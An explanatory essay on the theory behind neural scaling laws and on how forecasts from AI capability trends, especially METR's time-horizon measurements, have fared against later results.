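A language model has to represent tens of thousands of tokens, and many more abstract concepts, as directions in a space with perhaps a few thousand dimensions. The number of dimensions is the model's width, m. Only m directions can be exactly at right angles to each other, but far more can be nearly so. Packing in extra features this way is called superposition, and it makes the features interfere slightly with each other. For random directions, the squared overlap between two features averages 1/m. If this interference causes part of the loss, doubling the width should halve that part.

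Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, tested this by training a small network to compress 10,240 features into m numbers and then recover them. They controlled how many features it kept by adjusting weight decay. When the network kept only the most common features, the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did, as in the skill-counting argument. When it kept all of them in overlapping directions, the loss fell roughly as 1/m whether the frequencies followed a power law, an exponential or a straight line. The exponent rose above 1 only when a few features were much more common than the rest.

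They then examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The squared overlaps in the output layer roughly followed 1/m, and the part of the loss due to model size fell as width increased, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. This is close to the predicted value of 1, which lies slightly outside the error bar. The result is still better evidence than the skill-counting theory has, because the predicted exponent can't be adjusted to fit the data.

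Predicting the exponent for parameters also requires knowing how developers increase a model's width, m, as they increase its parameter count, N. In the Chinchilla family, N grew as about m^2.52, so a loss proportional to 1/m should fall as N^(−0.40). The measured exponent was −0.35. Adding layers without adding width would not reduce interference. Liu and colleagues expect this to matter above 70 billion parameters, where developers have mostly made models deeper, and think the loss there may follow a different law, set by depth.

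### Power laws from random walks

Most explanations trace the power law in the loss to a power law in the data, such as the one in word frequencies. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the data needs a power law by training transformers on data without any. They made a random network of about 8,000 points, each representing a token, and 50,000 links. They then generated sequences by walking from point to point, picking uniformly at random among the current point's links at each step. Almost all points had similar numbers of links, and correlations along a walk decayed exponentially.

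The loss still followed power laws in both model size and data. Measured by squared error, a power law fitted the curves for data about 24 times better than an exponential did, and the curves for size nearly 7 times better. The team then made the data gradually more like language. They started with sequences that reproduced only how often one token follows another in web text, then used text generated by small transformers, and finally real web text. The table gives average exponents for two-layer transformers.

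| Training data | Exponent for size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks, no power laws | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Token pairs from web text | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

So a power law in the loss doesn't require one in the data. Power laws in language may still affect the exponents of language models. The size exponent halves between the first and last rows of the table, which is some reason to think the data matter. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that power laws might develop in a network's internal activity even when its input has none.

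A simpler program that only counts how often each point follows another has an excess loss that falls as 1/D, faster than the transformers' D^(−0.75). The architecture and the training method must therefore contribute to the exponent. When the team trained two-layer transformers on web text with longer passages, larger batches and a different rule for scaling the learning rate, the exponent for size was 0.35 instead of 0.50.

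Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that the power law in model size might vanish if one could find the best possible optimiser for each size. Small models could often represent a better solution than the one they learn. If so, a scaling law partly measures how often small models end up in poor local optima.

### Are the exponents universal?

Two of the authors of the superposition study have since proposed nearly the opposite. In *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026), a position paper from June, they argue that current language models all share the same exponents, and that the data and the details of the architecture change only the coefficients. Their formula is

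L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

Here τ is training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all steps, m is the width, ℓ is the number of layers, and L₀ is the irreducible loss. The width term comes from superposition. The depth term assumes that layers make similar small corrections whose errors average out. The time term comes from softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. As the network assigns more probability to the right token, the gradient shrinks, and the loss falls more slowly, as a power law in training time.

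The familiar scaling laws follow from this formula. A transformer has N ≈ 12m²ℓ parameters, and for fixed N the loss is lowest when m/ℓ = c_m/(2c_ℓ). Width and depth should therefore each grow as N^(1/3), and the loss due to size falls as N^(−1/3). If every step uses fresh text, training time is roughly proportional to data, so the data exponent is also one third. With the best split of compute, N and D both grow as √C, and the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6).

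| Exponent for | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 0.33 | 0.31 to 0.37 (four Pythia models) |
| Width | 1 | 0.91 (four model families) |
| Parameters | 0.33 | 0.35 (Chinchilla refit) |
| Data | 0.33 | 0.37 (Chinchilla refit) |
| Compute | 0.17 | 0.18 (implied by the refit) |

The agreement is impressive for a theory with no adjustable exponents, but every model in the table predates the theory. The formula should hold only for large, well-trained models, so Liu and Gore excluded the two smallest Pythia models from the fit for width and depth, and some undertrained runs from the Chinchilla fit. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla data one model size at a time and found data exponents mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. The exponents in their own experiments also vary far too much for a single universal class, unless two-layer transformers fall outside it.

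If the hypothesis is right, developers should try to reduce the coefficients. Under a one-sixth law, halving the reducible loss takes 64 times the compute, so halving the coefficient would lower the loss as much as a 64-fold larger training run. Liu and Gore cite Muon, a newer optimiser that seems to speed up training by a constant factor without changing the exponent much.

They also argue that pretraining runs short of training steps before it runs short of text, so reusing good text should keep helping. Muennighoff and colleagues' results support this for the first few passes over the same text but count against it for later passes.

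### The case for a mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues think that work of this kind will grow into a science they call learning mechanics. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule, and a theory of deep learning could likewise predict a network's loss without following each parameter. It would aim to be accurate for typical networks and data, whereas the classical bounds have to hold in the worst case.

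When gradient descent uses the whole dataset at every step, the largest curvature of the loss tends to rise until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays there. Above that value, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, as in a run with too little warmup, and these growing oscillations push the run towards regions of lower curvature. A learning rate of 0.02 should therefore give a curvature of about 100. No theorem guarantees this rule for every network, but experiments on several architectures agree with it.

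One objection is that capable people have looked for a theory for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that the systems worth explaining are recent, that experiments on them are easy to run and let researchers inspect every parameter, and that other sciences also took decades. They answer the complaint that language models are too complicated by saying that a theory of one part can be useful before anyone has a theory of the whole. They agree with those who say the field needs a theory of data, but think it also needs a theory of how networks learn from data.

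They also consider whether a low-level theory would miss what people care about, such as a model's abilities and goals. They compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its behaviour to psychology, and expect all three to be necessary. This seems right, but it means accepting that a successful learning mechanics might be of little help in judging whether a model is honest.

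The last objection is that AI will work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues expect breakthroughs to come from people working with AI, and argue that people need a theory they can follow in order to oversee AI. The argument about oversight is the stronger one, given how many famous mathematical problems AI systems solved later in 2026.

The best practical evidence for their view is hyperparameter transfer. Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate, and the best values for a small model are often wrong for a large one. The sum of a neuron's n weighted inputs grows as √n when the weights are random, at the start of training, but a training step changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the combined effect of the changes grows as n. With an optimiser such as Adam, which moves each weight by a similar amount, doubling the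 width doubles the effect of a step unless the learning rate for those weights is halved.

Maximal update parameterisation, or μP, builds a correction of this kind into each layer. Yang and Hu derived it in 2021 by working out which corrections let a network's internal features keep changing however wide the network is. In 2022 Yang and colleagues showed that, with μP, the best learning rate for a transformer hardly changes with width, so developers can tune a narrow model and reuse its settings in a wide one.

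The theory does not fully explain why transfer works so well. It describes the limit of infinite width, but transfer is useful only if the best settings stop changing at widths small enough to tune in practice. Later studies suggest that the settings stop changing this early because a few statistics of the network converge quickly as width grows.

### Has any theory predicted an exponent in advance?

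Simon and colleagues regard predicting an exponent from first principles as a decisive test of any theory of scaling laws. In April 2026 they wrote that no framework could do this reliably in realistic settings. They mention one paper as progress, *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026). Its idea is that more training text lets a model use words from further back in the text.

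The theory needs two measurements. The correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^(−β), and the uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n, approaches its floor as n^(−γ). In a dataset of D tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about D^(−1/2). A model can therefore detect a correlation only if n^(−β) is larger than D^(−1/2), so the furthest useful token is about D^(1/(2β)) places back. If the model makes good use of everything within that distance, its reducible loss falls as

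D^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories, β is 0.88 and γ is 0.325, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. Ten times the data should let a model use context about 3.7 times as long and cut the reducible loss to 65 per cent of its previous value. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. Cagnetta and colleagues trained small transformers on both collections, and the measured exponents agreed with the predictions within the error over most of the range.

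This is the closest anyone has come to deriving an exponent for real text. They found β by counting tokens and never fitted the theory to the slope it was meant to predict. However, they had to estimate γ from trained models, because nobody can count every possible passage of ten or twenty tokens. They measured how loss fell with context length in the model trained on the most data, so the prediction came after much of the training. Other architectures gave similar values of γ, which suggests that γ is a property of the text.

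The theory also predicts that its law should fail when the useful distance gets close to a model's fixed context length. The model can't look back any further, so its curve should flatten. Consistent with this, the predicted slope fitted best in the experiments for models with longer contexts. But the useful distance in those experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, while current models have contexts of over 100,000 tokens and train on trillions.

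Liu and Gore's universal exponent of one third is about twice these predictions. They suggest that both could be right, with the smaller exponents applying early in training, while the model still spreads its probability over many tokens, and one third applying later. In that case, the TinyStories curve should get steeper with more data, provided the context is long enough. Cagnetta and colleagues' formula predicts that the exponent will stay at 0.185, so a larger experiment could distinguish between the two predictions.

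No theory has yet predicted a large language model's scaling exponent before anyone measured it, or predicted a break in its scaling law that a later run confirmed. The best advance forecast of a large model's loss is still OpenAI's for GPT-4, which came from a fitted curve. μP is the clearest case of theory coming first, but it predicts which settings to use, not how low the loss will go.

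## Why forecasters use trends, and how their forecasts have fared

Developers have to decide the size and budget of their next model, and order chips and data centres years ahead, without a theory that predicts how good the model will be. A theorem could help only if its assumptions held for the planned model, and they seldom do. Most convergence proofs, for example, apply only to networks far wider than anyone builds. Developers can instead extrapolate a curve fitted to previous runs, which mainly requires the next run to resemble them.

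Public tests are another reason forecasters use trends. Anyone who can run a model can check its score, whatever they think explains it. In 2012 a neural network won the annual ImageNet photo-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15 per cent, against 26 per cent for the runner-up. Many researchers who had preferred convex methods switched to neural networks within a few years, although nobody had proved anything new about them. Hoeffding's bound applies only to the model that was tested, so people have to extrapolate to predict how the next one will score.

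### The alchemy exchange

Some researchers found this way of working embarrassing. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht received an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for an older paper on kernel machines, the convex methods that had once displaced neural networks. According to Synced (2017), Rahimi, then at Google, said in the acceptance speech that "machine learning has become alchemy". Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) explains the charge that the field relies more and more on tricks that work well but people understand very poorly.

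Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, replied within days in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. LeCun called the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong, because inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. Steam engines, for instance, ran for over a century before anyone worked out thermodynamics. LeCun compared sticking to methods that have a theory with looking for lost car keys under a streetlight.

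Rahimi and LeCun disagreed less than the word "alchemy" suggests. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi wrote that the problem was teaching and that mathematics for its own sake wouldn't help. He said newcomers needed simple experiments and simple theorems that show why a method works. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht added that they had used "alchemy" to mean a method that gets practical results, not as an insult.

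The history of scaling laws supports both of them. Nobody has yet derived the exponents, so OpenAI was right not to wait for a derivation in 2020. But developers also wasted compute because they understood scaling poorly, building models too large for their data until DeepMind ran roughly the kind of experiment Rahimi had asked for.

### Is extrapolation baseless?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who often criticise exaggerated claims about AI, went further in 2024 and called the extrapolation of these trends baseless. They argued that a scaling law forecasts only how well a model predicts text, and that no law governs when the new abilities users care about will appear. They also thought that developers might already have used most of the good training data.

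Their best argument was that past data on a trend don't show when it will end. Processor clock speeds rose for decades and stopped in the 2000s, when manufacturers decided that faster clocks were too expensive. Aircraft stopped getting faster in the 1970s because buyers cared more about fuel. They wrote that language models might have a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling left, or none.

Some of this held up well. OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat for most of three years after GPT-4, and much of the progress came from reinforcement learning. Narayanan and Kapoor had named programming as an area where training on a model's own attempts might work well. But dismissing the trends would have led to bad forecasts, because models kept gaining abilities and the loss fell steeply again in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor had also pointed to poor results on unfamiliar problems, which is hard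 to reconcile with how quickly models improved on ARC-AGI-3.

A trend line can't show when the trend will end. Forecasts from trends still have a basis, because forecasters can count how often similar trends have broken in the past and measure by how much.

### What a trend over time assumes

Most public forecasts of AI plot ability against time. Unlike scaling laws, these trends leave out compute, so forecasters who extend them assume that spending will keep growing and that hardware and methods will keep improving at their recent rates.

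Suppose a model's ability grows as the square root of effective compute, meaning raw compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Each year spending doubles, chips deliver 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, and methods become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows ninefold a year and ability triples, doubling every 7.6 months. If spending levels off, effective compute grows only 4.5-fold a year and ability takes 11 months to double.

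Small differences in the doubling time matter a great deal. If H₀ is today's value and T the doubling time, the value after a time t is

H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/T)

If the task length a system can handle starts at one hour and doubles every 7 months, it reaches about 11 hours after two years and about 116 hours, or three working weeks, after four. If it doubles every 4 months, it reaches 64 hours after two years and 4,096 hours, or about two working years, after four.

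### How METR measures a time horizon

The example in hours comes from METR's time horizon, the best-known calendar trend in AI. METR gives the same tasks to people and to AI systems, and measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the procedure for a suite of 228 tasks, such as implementing a function or training a classifier.

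METR first has software engineers attempt each task, usually about four times, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29 per cent of the tasks it had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's figure. Each AI system then attempts every task several times without help, and a program marks the results. For each system METR fits a curve for the probability p of success on a task that takes a person a time t:

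log( p/(1 − p) ) = α − β · log₂ t

Here α reflects the system's ability, and β reflects how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. The left side is zero there, so log₂ t = α/β.

With t in minutes, α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, a system succeeds on 95 per cent of four-minute tasks, 50 per cent of 128-minute tasks and 24 per cent of eight-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon is 26 minutes. These numbers are invented, but they are close to those for GPT-5, which had a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes at its release in August 2025, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a comment thread. The horizon doesn't measure how long the AI system takes. It describes only tasks like those in the suite, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a system can do whatever a person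 can do in two hours.

The last step is to plot each leading model's horizon against its release date, with a logarithmic scale for the horizon. Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, and the slope gives the doubling time. The success curves are fitted without dates, so the method does not force the points onto a line.

METR first estimated in March 2025 that time horizons had doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) revised the estimate using more tasks. The long-run figure stayed at 7 months, but the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Much of the change came from the choice of tasks. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55 per cent and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent, although neither model had changed.

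### Running out of tasks

By early 2026 the best models could complete most of the tasks in the suite. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein on such results: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

The interval is so wide because the 50 per cent point had moved to task lengths at which the suite had few tasks. METR's suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. When a system succeeds on nearly every task, estimating even its current horizon requires extrapolation, and choices in the analysis affect the result more. METR (2026) found that correcting one mistake in its curve fitting cut recent horizons by up to 20 per cent and affected earlier ones less.

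In November 2026, METR published a new suite of much longer and more open-ended tasks, with a report titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), citing The Information, gives the main figures in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

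Results were less impressive on tasks where no program could grade the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's researchers scored new evaluations designed by models and judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. But METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. A trend needs many comparable scores, and each score on these tasks takes an expert's time and depends on the expert's opinion.

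A task's length may stop being a good measure of its difficulty. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that people can seldom split a one-hour debugging job among several workers, but nearly every year-long project consists of shorter pieces. An AI system that reliably does two-week tasks might therefore manage much longer projects if other copies of it plan and divide the work. Cotra thinks this probably won't work fully, because dividing a six-month project well might itself take two months.

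### How far to trust the horizons

Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data for 26 AI systems, using a flexible curve instead of a straight line to relate task difficulty to the logarithm of the time humans take. The curve predicted held-out results better. It was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, but a doubling may not represent the same amount of progress at every horizon length. Nobody knows what the curve looks like for tasks that take months.

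METR's figures for how long each task takes people are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR's figures show, every horizon doubles and the trend line moves up without getting steeper. But an error that grows with task length would make the slope wrong as well, for example if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

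Some early points also depended on very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the original suite had only six tasks between two and four hours long, most of them from cybersecurity contests. A developer could have raised its model's horizon noticeably by training on such contests.

### Benchmark horizons and real work

The technology writer Ramez Naam disputes how long the horizons are. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares them with data from OpenAI and Google on AI use inside the two companies. At 80 per cent success, the horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

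The inferred horizons in that comparison are converted from each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not measured by METR. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the index. The internal figures come from work inside the companies. Naam also gives a frontier estimate of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons must be about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Thirty-three times 12 minutes is 6.6 hours.

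Most of the difference probably comes from the tasks and the choice of the 80 per cent horizon, rather than from the conversion. GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon was a bit under a fifth of its 50 per cent horizon. Applying that ratio to a 40-hour working week gives about 7 hours, close to Naam's 6.6. This is a rough check, since the models may not be the same.

The difference looks smaller at 50 per cent. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a 50 per cent horizon of perhaps two to three hours on OpenAI's own work, and a working week is 13 to 20 times as long. Results also varied widely by task. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models.

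Naam answers several critics in an addendum. One objection is that some real tasks are impossible, as when a researcher asks an agent to make a bad idea work, whereas people have completed most of METR's tasks. If a tenth of tasks are impossible, a system has to succeed at 89 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. On the invented curve above, this shortens the 80 per cent horizon from 26 minutes to 12, but the 50 per cent horizon only from 128 minutes to 99. If a fifth are impossible, no system has an 80 per cent horizon. Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data.

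Naam's claim about growth is less convincing than the one about level. According to Naam, OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that success on the two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. With the slope of 0.6 used earlier, that is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or about one every four months, close to METR's trend. Both findings could be true if the agents got better at long jobs without becoming much more reliable at short ones.

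So a METR horizon greatly overstates the length of job that a manager can expect an AI system to finish. It may still be a fair guide to how fast that length is growing.

### Misses in both directions

In 2021, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest in which forecasters predicted benchmark scores for June 2022. They expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, to be about 13 per cent, but it was 50 per cent. They expected 57 per cent on MMLU, and the best score was 67.5 per cent. Progress was slower than they expected on a test of whether image classifiers withstand deliberately altered pictures.

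Some expectations for 2025 were too high. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) writes that he had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an 8-hour time horizon by that August. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. Horizons doubled about every 135 days that year, faster than the historical 210 days but without a jump.

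Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show how hard it is to adjust a trend by judgement. In January, when the longest measured horizon was about 5 hours, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40. In March, after the February release of Opus 4.6, Cotra called that forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. METR's November figure was about a working week, measured on a new suite that isn't strictly comparable. If a working week counts as 40 hours, the January median was too low and the March guess was too high, although the year had a few weeks left.

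Simple extrapolation did well here, but a forecaster still had to decide how far back the relevant trend went. METR's January report gave Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a horizon of 5.3 hours. At the report's doubling time since 2023, 131 days, the horizon would reach 37 hours after one year. At its long-run doubling time of 7 months, the horizon would reach only 17 or 18 hours.

*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI systems take over AI research within about two years, has a mixed record. Commenters in tdo's thread noted in August 2025 that the scenario projected a score of 85 per cent that month on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best score was about 75. The scenario also projected that by the end of 2025, AI would complete 4-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time, while GPT-5 had just managed 25-minute tasks at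 that rate. Naam estimates that the task lengths it projects for now are more than 110 times those that AI systems inside OpenAI and Google can handle.

On another measure, *AI 2027* looks too cautious. Mowshowitz puts METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up in AI R&D at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. Outsiders can't check that estimate as thoroughly as they could check a result on a shared test. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

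### How trends in other technologies have held up

AI's history is too short to show how often its trends break, but other technologies have longer records. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) studied the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, plastics and beer. They made forecasts from past dates, using only the data available at the time, and compared them with what happened. They made over 6,000 such forecasts, looking up to 20 years ahead.

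Their model is a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ its average yearly change, and n(t) a random shock with standard deviation K. In a model where the points scatter around a fixed line, a bad year has no lasting effect. In a random walk every shock is permanent, so the errors add up. If the forecaster estimates μ and K from m yearly changes, the expected squared error τ years ahead is

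K² · (m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from the accumulating shocks, and the τ²/m term from error in the estimated drift. In long-range forecasts, the drift error contributes more than the shocks. The table applies the formula to transistors, for which K was 0.24. Each entry is the factor by which a forecast is typically too high or too low.

| Years ahead | With 5 yearly changes | With 20 yearly changes |
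|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 6.4 | 2.7 |

Transistor costs fell by a factor of about 150 per decade, so a forecast could be off by a factor of 6.4 and still clearly get the direction right. An error of that size would make a forecast useless for a technology that improves by 2 per cent a year. The data available to AI forecasters are nearer to the column for five changes, since METR's series begins in 2019 and has only a few models in its early years.

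Farmer and Lafond found that trends sometimes break, but not so badly or so often that forecasting becomes impossible. This is the best answer to the charge that extrapolation is baseless, but it needs some discounting because they began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement over the full record. One of those was nuclear power, whose costs rose, and someone forecasting in 1960 could not have known to leave it out. Experts also misjudged nuclear power, and for decades their forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by about a factor of three.

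Forecasters can also predict progress from effort instead of dates. Moore's law, as these studies use the term, has costs falling exponentially with time. Wright's law has them falling with cumulative production, which makes it more like a scaling law. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes an earlier comparison in which Wright's law forecast best and Moore's law was close behind. The two laws make nearly the same predictions when production grows exponentially, but diverge when it stops growing. A scaling law and a calendar trend for AI would diverge in the same way if spending on compute levelled off.

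### Making an extrapolation more trustworthy

A forecast is most valuable when its author publishes it before the result and includes a range as well as a central figure. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from smaller runs before training had finished, and Cotra's percentiles let readers see by March that the January forecast was likely to be wrong. For an existing trend, the closest substitute is Farmer and Lafond's method of hiding the most recent data and trying to predict them.

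Fitting several plausible curves to several stretches of data shows how much a forecast depends on choices that the data can't settle. In METR's case, using a short stretch instead of a long one changed a one-year forecast by a factor of two. A forecast should also have a much wider range if it extends over a period several times longer than the data covers.

A calendar forecast should also state what it assumes about compute and spending. If the trend slows, readers can tell whether money ran short or the returns to compute fell, which they can't do for the flat years in OpenAI's loss series.

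Finally, forecasters need to check their measure against what they want to predict. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and developers have focused their training. A forecaster interested in research or office work should find data from that work, as Naam did, and test whether it rises at the same rate as the benchmark. If it does, the benchmark's trend can be useful even if the benchmark badly misstates the level of performance on that work.
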